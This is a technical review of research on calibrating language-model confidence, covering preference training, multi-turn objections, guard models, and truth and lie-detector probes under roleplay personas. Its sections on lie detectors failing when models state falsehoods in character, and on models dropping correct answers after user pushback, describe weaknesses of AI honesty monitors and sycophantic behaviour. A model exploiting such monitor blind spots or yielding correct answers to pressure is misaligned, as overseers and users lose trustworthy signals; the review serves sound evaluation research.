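A base model is trained only to predict the next token, by minimising log loss. Log loss is a proper score, so if a model gives its answers a probability of 0.7 when such answers are right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving to 0.6. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves that a model is calibrated on the meaning of its answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. It also argues, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn. This requires the model to be able to predict its answer before it writes the first word.

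The experiments tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. A model's confidence was the share of its 50 sampled replies to a question that had the most common meaning. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or one sentence. Many models with further training were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

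Mistral-7B was significantly miscalibrated after fine-tuning on example instructions and replies, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes replies that people preferred more probable relative to those they rejected. The base model and a version that had only the fine-tuning, which still used log loss, were better calibrated. Learning to answer like an assistant therefore doesn't explain the miscalibration by itself.

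Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. Their most common answer was almost always right, but the share of samples that gave it was lower than its accuracy. A calibrator fitted on short answers could therefore be wrong for the same model and questions when the replies include reasoning.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. Even if only 70% of people prefer one reply to another, preference training can push the model to favour that reply nearly all the time. On multiple-choice questions, such a model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right.

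They also tested whether a temperature fitted on some questions works on others. They fitted it on 3,000 questions from three exam datasets, then applied it to 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after scaling.

| Model after preference training | Same datasets | ARC-Challenge |
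|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

The transferred temperature reduced the error for all four models, though by only 12% for Olmo 2, compared with 74% for Vicuna. This fits the earlier rule for overconfident models, since the source error was always less than twice the target error. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, and passed over the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. The raw errors are therefore examples of how bad calibration can be after preference training and can't be used to estimate the typical error.

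### A chatbot that learned to express doubt

In *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) fitted a calibrator to BlenderBot, a chit-chat model with 2.7 billion parameters. BlenderBot answered 4.8% of trivia questions correctly. It sounded confident in 29% of its answers, but only 14% of those were right.

Their calibrator is a small network that takes BlenderBot's internal activations as input and estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted it on 50,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer string. On about 5,000 other TriviaQA questions, its ECE was 0.018.

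That figure is weak evidence that the calibrator works, because one that always returned 4.8% would also have an ECE near zero. Log loss is more informative. The calibrator's log loss was 0.165, lower than the constant's score of about 0.193, so it could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It gave only 28 answers a more than 50% chance of being right.

Mielke and colleagues then used the probability to choose the wording. A fine-tuned version of BlenderBot rewrote each answer to sound confident if the probability was above 0.375 and doubtful otherwise. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793.

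The fitting and test questions both came from TriviaQA, so this experiment did not test transfer to chit-chat. A separate language model that read only the words predicted correctness about as well as the network with access to BlenderBot's activations. The calibrator may therefore have learned mostly which kinds of trivia question BlenderBot gets wrong, such as those that begin with "who", and that would be of little use in chit-chat.

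Later work, *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), studied whole conversations instead of single questions. It requires confidence to be calibrated at every turn and to rise as the conversation supplies more information. The researchers tested this with a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses. Widely used confidence scores had trouble meeting either requirement. P(Sufficient), a new score computed from the model's logits, did better but was still far from solving the problem.

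### Calibration after the user objects

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured how calibration changes when a user questions an assistant's answer. They asked three open chat models short factual questions and then replied with a random objection, such as "Are you certain about that?" or a suggestion of a different answer. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, given the conversation so far.

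ECE@T is the ECE computed only on turn T of each conversation. Pooling turns can hide errors at a single turn, just as pooling domains can hide errors in a single domain. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the ECE was 6.4% at the first turn and 26.4% at the second, but 9.4% when all turns were pooled.

Calibration worsened because the models gave up correct answers much more often than they corrected wrong ones, and their confidence didn't fall enough to reflect this. In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's confidence rose, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

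The table gives ECE on TriviaQA. "Question only" means the researchers scored the second-turn answer as if it were a direct reply to the original question, leaving out the conversation in between.

| Model | Raw, turn 1 | Raw, turn 2 | Raw, turn 2, question only | Platt, turn 2 | MTCal, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 26.4% | 8.1% | 26.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 28.9% | 3.1% |
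| Gemma-2-9B | 10.2% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Leaving out the conversation removes nearly all of the increase. An answer the model was talked into is improbable given the question alone, but probable when the input includes the objection. Both columns use the same subject matter and model, so the increase here comes from the input format.

Zhang and colleagues propose MTCal, a small network that reads the model's last hidden layer. They sort the answers at each turn into bins by raw confidence and train the network to output the accuracy of an answer's bin, rather than whether that individual answer is right. Grouping by turn was essential. At Llama's second turn, MTCal had an ECE of 2.3%, compared with 21.3% for the same network trained on bins that pooled all turns. Platt scaling uses only the confidence score, so it adjusts a 0.8 the same way before and after an objection.

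MTCal's improvement looks smaller on the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. Over all of Llama's turns on TriviaQA, the score fell from 0.222 for the raw confidence to 0.200 with MTCal. The probabilities became much better calibrated, but they still don't separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

Zhang and colleagues trained the calibrator MTCal on TriviaQA conversations and applied it unchanged to conversations about two other question sets, one of science questions and one of search queries. They report that this made only a marginal difference compared with training on the target set, and that MTCal still clearly beat Platt scaling. But all the conversations had the same form, with answers of one to four words and objections from the same list, so the experiment shows transfer only to new questions. Another study directly tested whether a calibrator fitted on single questions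 still works when such objections are raised.

### A probe frozen at the first turn

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations when the model first answered TriviaQA questions, then applied it, without refitting it, to the model's answers after the user's next message. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is correct, so its output is already a probability. Tran tested calibration only on questions that were not used to fit the probe. The model and questions were the same at both turns, and only the conversation was longer.

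The table covers 195 questions where the user said the answer was wrong and proposed an incorrect one. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%.

| Confidence score | ECE, turn 1 | ECE, turn 2 | AUROC, turn 1 | AUROC, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Token likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

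The probe's calibration error more than doubled. Its AUROC also fell, so refitting a strictly increasing calibrator on second-turn answers could correct the probabilities but not the ranking.

P(True), where the model judges its own answer, hardly changed on either measure. Stated confidence seems to have improved, but it averaged about 0.3 below accuracy at both turns. One message from the user made calibration look worse, better or unchanged, depending on which score was used.

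Tran's explanation is that the probe at least partly tracks whether the model keeps its answer, rather than whether the answer is true. When the user only asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's output rose by an average of 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. The pattern did not hold on unseen questions for four other models, so it is not a general property of probes.

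What the user says also matters a great deal. Tran tried several follow-up messages on the same 200 questions, 119 of which the model had answered correctly at first.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 | 57% |
| Says it seems wrong, offers no alternative | 12 | 71 | 30% |
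| Says it is wrong, gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 45% |
| Says it is wrong, gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | 85% |

Second turns therefore vary too much to treat as a single target domain. If mean confidence stayed at the original accuracy of 60%, the accuracy gap would imply a calibration error of at least 0.30 from overconfidence after an empty objection, and at least 0.25 from underconfidence after a correct hint. A calibrator fitted on second turns from one service could fail on another whose users object more often or know more.

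### Why turns are not independent cases

Tran's data show how much the earlier advice to resample whole conversations can matter. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 questions wrongly on both the first and second turns. When asked to answer again on later turns, it had corrected only one of them by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth, so ten turns of such a conversation contain little more information than a single turn.

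A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the effect. With N conversations of m turns each, and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of any two turns in the same conversation, the average outcome is about as precise as one from

N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent cases. For 100 conversations of ten turns and ρ = 0.9, that is 1,000 / 9.1, or about 110. Even at ρ = 0.5 it is only 182.

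Later turns can also come from a different set of conversations than earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues ended each conversation as soon as the model changed its answer, so ECE@4 covers only conversations in which the model kept its answer at the second and third turns. A difference between ECE@2 and ECE@4 may therefore reflect which conversations were left as well as how confidence changed within them. Comparing turns only among conversations that reached the later turn would remove this problem.

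### Drift without any objection

Confidence might also change when the user asks for more detail. Harshavardhan (2026) tested this on three leading models of early 2026 in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*. Each initial answer was followed by four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Harshavardhan measured how much the model's stated confidence changed from the first turn to the fifth.

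| Model | All questions | Open-ended questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | −0.094 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | +0.004 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | +0.026 |

Only Claude's overall change was statistically significant, and no model changed on factual questions. If the differences are real, a single correction for later turns would not suit every model, since Claude became less confident and GPT-5.2, if anything, became more confident. But each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, five of them open-ended.

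The study's figures for calibration error are harder to trust. Harshavardhan takes the rise in GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.355 to 0.629 as evidence that conversation disrupts calibration, but the ECE also jumped up and down between turns. Gemini's five values were 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333, almost exactly 5/15, 3/15, 5/15, 1/15 and 5/15. A model that is nearly certain of all 15 answers would produce these values if that many were marked wrong. The jumps may therefore come mostly from how the open-ended questions were marked, since by design they have no single correct answer.

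A control condition supports the same conclusion. Harshavardhan also asked Gemini the same question five times in separate chats, and the ECE fell from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second. The paper describes this as natural improvement, but the model could not have learned from the earlier chats because it could not remember them.

### Guard models on prompts and replies

The studies so far concern whether an answer is true. A guard model instead classifies a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or harmful, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks of prompts and replies.

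All the models tested were poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another, which consists of harmful requests.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. Liu and colleagues split one benchmark by the ten models whose replies it contains. The ECE of Llama-Guard2 was 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr, and another guard's ranged from 3.0% to 30.1%. Some of this spread must be noise, since each subset is only a fraction of the benchmark. The replies all answer adversarial prompts, and on such prompts the guards were generally worse calibrated when judging the prompt than when judging the reply. Still,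 a service that replaces its chatbot should recheck its guard's calibration, even if its users and the guard stay the same.

One reason may be that a guard model's score for a reply depends partly on the prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every reply with a blank space and had three versions of Llama-Guard classify the reply. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after safe prompts but 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. In a longer conversation, a dark opening scene could similarly raise the harm score of a harmless later line.

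Liu and colleagues tested a frozen calibrator by fitting one temperature for each guard on XSTest, a small benchmark, and using it unchanged on all the others. They conclude that temperature scaling helps even though XSTest may differ from the target data. Their published results, averaged here over the guards with XSTest kept separate, support this conclusion for replies but not for prompts.

| Tested on | Raw ECE | ECE with the XSTest temperature | Cases made worse |
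|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest prompts, used for fitting | 15.6% | 11.1% | 0 of 6 |
| Six other sets of prompts | 22.0% | 22.1% | 15 of 36 |
| Four sets of replies | 21.3% | 19.8% | 11 of 36 |

On replies, the temperature lowered the average error of eight of the nine guards. It raised the average error of MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, from 11.4% to 14.5%. As with the stronger language-model judges in the previous section, a correction fitted on other text was riskier for a guard whose raw scores were already good.

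Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It feeds the guard a blank input, records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and divides all later probabilities by them before rescaling them to sum to 1. The odds of "unsafe" are therefore multiplied by

P(safe | blank) / P(unsafe | blank).

For Llama-Guard, which gives a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, this factor is about 3. WildGuard gives it 99.5%, so its factor is 199, which raises a 10% chance that a prompt is harmful to 96%. This correction reduced WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on the harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a general moderation benchmark.

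On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average error of the other five guards by between 0.2 and 2.9 percentage points. On replies, it made seven of the nine guards worse, nearly tripling MD-Judge's error to 33.3%. A related method, batch calibration, estimates a guard's bias from its average score on the unlabelled target text. It raised the average error on prompts for all six guards tested. Liu and colleagues suspect that the share of harmful prompts varied too much between benchmarks, so the method corrected for a high rate of harm as if it were bias.

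### Which studies froze a calibrator

Several of these studies show only that raw scores become better or worse calibrated. That is a reason to doubt a calibrator, but these studies don't measure how well one works.

| Study | Frozen calibrator | Fitted on | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Temperature | Exam questions | Questions from another exam |
| Zhang and colleagues | MTCal | Conversations about trivia | Similar conversations about other questions |
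| Tran | Probe with probability output | First answers | Answers after the user's next message |
| Liu and colleagues | Temperature | XSTest | Other prompts and replies |
| Mielke and colleagues | None transferred | Trivia questions | More questions from the same dataset |
| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | None | – | – |
| Harshavardhan | None | – | – |

Tran's test, which isolates the effect of conversation, produced the clearest failure. Transfer succeeded for Xiao and colleagues and for MTCal when the questions changed but the format stayed the same. In the guard-model test, the text and the marking rules could both differ between benchmarks, and some inputs included a reply as well as a prompt, so its mixed results can't be traced to one cause.

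None of the studies fitted a calibrator on ordinary prose and applied it to everyday conversation between people. Most of their outcomes are short factual answers that a program or another model can grade, or safety labels for a single exchange. Grading the answers proved difficult in the one study with open-ended questions.

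## What tests on roleplay and personas show

No published study appears to fit a calibrator on ordinary text and report its calibration error on roleplay, so the evidence is indirect. Some researchers have applied probes fitted on ordinary facts to models playing a character, but they report how well the probes rank statements, not whether the probabilities are accurate. Others have measured how a persona changes the confidence a model states, without fitting a calibrator.

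### A truth probe moved from plain statements to chat

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closest to a transfer test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They asked whether a model playing Charles Darwin only repeats Darwin's mistaken beliefs or also represents them internally as true. They fitted a truth probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations, using 800 true and 800 false statements in plain text, then applied it to statements inside a chat, where a template marks who is speaking.

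On held-out statements in the chat format, the probe ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. A probe fitted and tested in the same format reaches about 0.98. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the direction separating true from false stays the same and only the offset changes, so the chat format raises or lowers all scores together. They therefore interpret only the differences between scores.

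As a hypothetical example of how such an offset affects a calibrated probe, suppose the probe gives each plain statement one of four probabilities. It uses all four equally often, and statements are true at the rate it gives. In chat, the same statements are true just as often, but the probe's log-odds for each one are lower by 2.

| Probability in plain text | Share that are true | Probability in chat | Probability in chat after adding 2 to the log-odds |
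|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.055 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The ECE rises from 0 to 0.285, while AUROC stays at 0.85. As with label shift, temperature scaling can't repair the probabilities, but a fitted intercept b repairs them completely. Log loss is lowest where

Σᵢ (σ(zᵢ + b) − yᵢ) = 0,

so the best intercept makes the average probability equal the share of true statements. In chat the average is 0.21 and the share is 0.50, and only b = 2 closes that gap. If the change really is a pure offset, a team could even find b without labelling individual statements, as long as it knew what share of them are true.

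However, the published results don't establish that the change is purely an offset. A change of slope would also leave AUROC unchanged while making the probabilities too extreme or too close to 0.5, and Llama's lower AUROC suggests that the chat format also reordered some statements. For Llama, the transfer works only when the probe reads activations from deeper layers, such as layer 56, and the probe falls to chance at layers 24 to 30.

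A persona also shifts the scores of some statements more than others. For each of 15 historical personas, Sturgeon and colleagues compared two kinds of false statement on similar topics: those the persona would have believed (for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether carries light) and those the persona would have rejected. A system prompt describing the persona raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by 0.86 relative to the rejected ones. If these scores are log-odds, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the odds differ by a factor of e^0.86, or 2.4. An intercept that is right for the rejected falsehoods would then give a believed one a score of 0.50 when it should be 0.30. A calibrator whose only input is the score can't correct this, for the same reason that it couldn't separate factual questions from banter.

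Sturgeon and colleagues also report "calibrated" scores, which rescale the probe's output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A score of 0.43 therefore doesn't mean a 43% chance of being true. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the scores of falsehoods the characters believe by only 0.05, although the model played its characters convincingly. Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview, raised them by 0.12.

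The deeper training also changed the direction that best separates true from false. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 after Open Character Training, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A service that only prompts its model to play a character may therefore need only a new intercept, while one that trains character models may need to fit a new probe.

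### Lie detectors that fail under a persona

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tests whether probes can recognise falsehoods that a model states in character. The 15 personas all reject established facts. Five are real-world, such as a flat-earther, five are fictional, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona, for a total of 8,916 answers. A language model filtered the answers, and the first author checked those that remained.

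In this study, a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant, so the flat-earther's claims are lies even though they are in character. This is one of several ways to define "correct" in roleplay, and the researchers chose it because a user may be misled whether or not the model is playing a character.

In the first test, each answer appears after the system prompt that produced it. All the true answers come after the assistant prompt and all the false ones after a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the personas. The last column comes from a separate test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it, for example "(13)" and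 "[11]" as answers to 7 + 6 when the prompt requires square brackets.

| What the probe was fitted on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in chat, some contradicting an instruction (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Short scenarios with honest or deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
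| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts stated in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false facts in plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |

Two further probes, each built from a single pair of answers, already failed in the first test.

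The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues instead placed both answers after the assistant prompt, so the drop in the second test is not simply a reaction to answers that the model would not have written after the given prompt. They suggest that many probes learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as following instructions or giving a likely answer. When each answer followed its own prompt, the true answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is improbable and also disobeys the prompt.

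The new probe's results support this explanation. Its training data include questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so the true answer differs from the obedient one. Adding those questions to the facts stated in chat raised the AUROC after the persona prompt from 0.885 to about 0.98.

But this explanation is incomplete. The probe fitted on truthful and dishonest replies did very badly on the formatting test but still worked well under personas. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for such confusions with AUROCs of at least 0.99, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The researchers conclude that there are probably other confusions they haven't found.

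Fictional characters were the hardest for the new probe on all three models. Its AUROC for the wizard was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B when both answers followed the persona prompt. This may be because novels and fan writing describe fictional worlds so fully that a model's knowledge of them is entangled with its knowledge of the real one. If so, good results on historical or merely mistaken characters could overstate how well the probe would work on a service whose users mostly play in fictional worlds.

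The probe fitted on plain text had an AUROC of only 0.607 to 0.628 on Llama, while Sturgeon and colleagues got 0.92 from a similar probe on the same model. Sturgeon and colleagues tested plain facts without a persona, but the layer and token at which the probe is read probably matter too. Von Klinski and colleagues read theirs at layer 18, far from the deep layers where Sturgeon and colleagues found that the probe transfers. Reading it at the marker that ends the turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the AUROC after the persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Some apparent failures in roleplay may therefore come from reading the probe at the wrong layer or token.

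### Why a calibrator cannot restore the ranking

A strictly increasing calibrator leaves AUROC unchanged, so after temperature scaling the "Did you lie?" probe would still have an AUROC of 0.328 under the persona prompt. Isotonic regression can merge scores but can't reverse their order. Suppose a reversed probe gives half the answers 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and that 65% of the first group and 35% of the second are true. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing function, which here assigns 0.5 to both groups. The resulting scores have an ECE of zero but no longer distinguish the two groups.

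A Platt fit with a negative slope could reverse the scores and return 0.65 and 0.35. That would recover some information, but only while the persona prompt is in force. After the assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe ranks answers almost perfectly, so the reversed calibrator would give the highest probabilities to the lies. A service that switches between an assistant and a character would need to track which prompt applies to each reply. A probe that works under both prompts would be safer.

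A low ECE after refitting can hide this problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested several confidence scores for tools that interpret a model's internal activations, using 20 secret words. When fitted on a random half of the samples and tested on the other half, all four types of calibrator brought the ECE of almost every score close to zero, including the least informative scores. Only AUROC still distinguished good scores from bad ones. Calibrators fitted on ten of the words did less well on the other ten, because some words were harder than others.

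A high AUROC also doesn't show that one calibrator will work for every persona. Von Klinski and colleagues computed AUROCs separately for each persona and then averaged them, so the averages would be the same even if the wizard's scores were all far higher than the physician's. The new probe could have an AUROC of 0.976 and still need a different intercept for every character. Testing a single calibrator on answers from all the personas would show whether it does.

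### How personas change stated confidence

A probe needs access to a model's activations, but users of commercial models often have only the confidence stated in the output, which a persona can change directly. If a persona raises that confidence without changing accuracy, a calibrator fitted without the persona corrects none of the increase.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions from high school to expert level. The models answered ten questions at a time as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and estimated in a separate prompt how many of the ten answers would be right. Their estimates were higher for experts and lower for laymen, but their accuracy barely changed with the role.

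The prompts make this weaker evidence about roleplay than it first seems. When answering the questions, the model was told that it was an expert. When estimating confidence, it was told that a person called A was an expert and asked how many questions A could answer. Predicting a high score for a real expert is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to use that prediction as the model's confidence in its own answers, since calling the model an expert doesn't improve them.

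A second experiment by Xu and colleagues did ask for confidence in character, telling the model that it was a person of a certain race, gender and age. Llama and Claude were underconfident for every group, estimating fewer correct answers than they gave. GPT-4o's estimates were more balanced and varied little between groups. A calibrator fitted on an overconfident assistant would make Llama's and Claude's errors worse by lowering their confidence further. The differences between groups are less certain, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than those of other races, while its conclusion lists them among the personas that make most models underconfident.

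*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how assigned personalities affect models' confidence. Five models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query from 0 to 3, then stated their confidence in the rating from 0 to 100. Each model did this with no assigned personality and with ten different personalities, each high or low on one of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use. Low conscientiousness reduced overconfidence in all 24 combinations of model, search collection and prompt. High neuroticism also reduced it for every model except DeepSeek-v3. High conscientiousness made several models more confident when they were right but did little to reduce their confidence when they were wrong.

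Chen and colleagues describe the low-conscientiousness result as better calibration, but their measures can't show that. They use

- R_O = 1 − mean confidence in wrong ratings,
- R_U = mean confidence in correct ratings,
- HMR = 2 · R_O · R_U / (R_O + R_U).

A judge that always states the same confidence c gets R_O = 1 − c and R_U = c, so its HMR is 2c(1 − c), whatever its accuracy. If the judge is right 90% of the time and always states 90%, it is perfectly calibrated but gets only 0.18. If it always states 50%, it is underconfident by 40 points but gets 0.50, the highest score a constant confidence can get. The results show that a casual, disorganised persona made the models less confident, but we would need an ECE or a proper score to tell whether their confidence came closer to their accuracy.

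Personalities also changed the ratings themselves. Low agreeableness, which made the models more critical, brought their ratings closer to human ones for every model and collection. For DeepSeek-v3 on one collection, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) rose from 0.275 to 0.308. So a persona can make a calibrator fitted without it wrong by changing how often the model is right, as well as how confident it sounds.

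### Why persona effects differ between studies

Both studies tested GPT-4o. Its estimates hardly varied when its persona was defined by race, gender and age, but its stated confidence fell when its persona had low conscientiousness. One likely reason for the difference is how the personas were written. Xu and colleagues used a single sentence, while Chen and colleagues wrote several sentences on how the person behaves and talks. The neurotic persona's prompt told the model to mention its doubts and voice insecurity, so the lower confidence may simply come from following an instruction about tone. But such instructions can't fully explain the results, because the extraverted persona's prompt told the model to speak with confidence, and only Llama-3-70B became clearly more overconfident.

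The scale may also leave little room for confidence to increase. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. If a model's stated confidence is already 95%, a bolder persona can raise it by at most five points, while a timid one can lower it by far more. Xu and colleagues left more room by asking for an estimate without asking for the answers. On expert-level physics questions, GPT-4o's estimate of its accuracy was 58% with this method and 71% when it answered and estimated in the same prompt. Its actual accuracy was about 41% in both cases.

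A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who gave it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on three benchmarks and found that the models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user. Chen and colleagues asked each model about a rating it had just given, which would make this bias likely. In the expert test, Xu and colleagues asked about a third person, which might avoid the bias.

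In roleplay, the same claim can come from the model's character or from the user's. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models were less overconfident when their answers were presented as if the user had written them. A calibrator fitted on a model's confidence in its own answers would therefore probably correct too much when the model judges a line the user wrote, so it has to be fitted and used with the same format.

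### Changes of user, character and context

Most of this evidence concerns the character the model plays. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2025) separates changes in character from two other changes that occur in a roleplay service. Its benchmark, RPGBench, has about 17,000 cases, each with a user profile, a character, the dialogue so far and a reference reply.

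| What changes | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| User | Users described in English | Users with German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds |
| Character | Real people | Characters from literature, film, theatre and games |
| Dialogue context | Four turns | Eight turns, or queries reworded with vocabulary from the training queries |

Li and colleagues fine-tuned eleven models on the training cases and had other language models compare the fine-tuned models' replies with the reference replies. The replies got worse as the test cases got further from the training cases.

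To measure the loss, they use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Here X is the user profile, character and dialogue, together with a piece of generated reasoning that connects them. A reply that suits its character and user shares a lot of information with X, while a generic reply shares little. The quality of a model's replies on a distribution of cases is

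R-EMI = I(X; model's reply) − I(X; reference reply),

and R-EMID is the R-EMI on the training distribution minus the R-EMI on the test distribution. A larger value means that quality fell more. Li and colleagues prove that

R-EMID ≤ √(2/3) · H · (√D_user + √D_character + √D_context) + 8·Δ^(1/4).

Each D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between distributions, for one part of the input. H is the greatest uncertainty about the reply for any input, and Δ limits how far the model's replies are from the reference replies overall. Because of the square roots, even small divergences add noticeably to the sum in brackets. A D_user of 0.01 adds 0.1, and a D_user of 0.04 adds 0.2.

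Li and colleagues found that a change of users carries the highest risk. The bound weights the three parts equally, so this ranking depends on how much each part changed in their data. Five new cultural backgrounds may simply be a bigger change than four extra turns.

R-EMID measures the quality of replies, so it doesn't directly test calibration. When quality drops, as when accuracy drops, the calibrator may still be right if confidence falls too. The bound also assumes that the right reply to a given input is distributed the same way in training and in use, so it doesn't cover conditional shift, such as when a site has its own rules for fiction.

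The three-way split still helps in designing a calibration test, because a team can change one part and keep the other two fixed. It could give the same user and opening scene to a physician, a wizard and a plain assistant, and compare the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Then it could keep the wizard and change the user. Tests of users who object or give hints show that a single message can disrupt calibration in ordinary question answering, but the persona studies did not vary the user. RPGBench could supply the cases, but its reference replies don't record whether a given reply is true, in character or harmful, so the team would have to add those labels.

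## How to repair a calibrator for the target text

Labelled roleplay is by far the most useful data for repairing a calibrator that is wrong on roleplay, and about 100 labels can remove most of the calibration error. Without them, a team has to borrow a correction from other domains or infer one from unlabelled text. Both approaches rely on assumptions that may not hold for roleplay.

### Refitting on about 100 target labels

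*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 100 labels help. The Pinocchio model is a language model that takes a question and another model's answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. It was trained on 32,419 graded answers from seven models. To test it on new domains, the researchers left groups of domains out of its training, then refitted its scores on about 100 labels from the missing domain. In a separate test, they used 100 labelled answers from each of four models absent from its training data.

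| Calibration | ECE on unseen domains | ECE on unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.271 | 0.259 |
| Platt, about 100 target labels | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic, about 100 target labels | 0.080 | 0.058 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both removed most of the error. Platt scaling did better on new domains and isotonic regression did better on new models, so neither is clearly better at this size. The figures pool several domains or models, which may hide errors in opposite directions.

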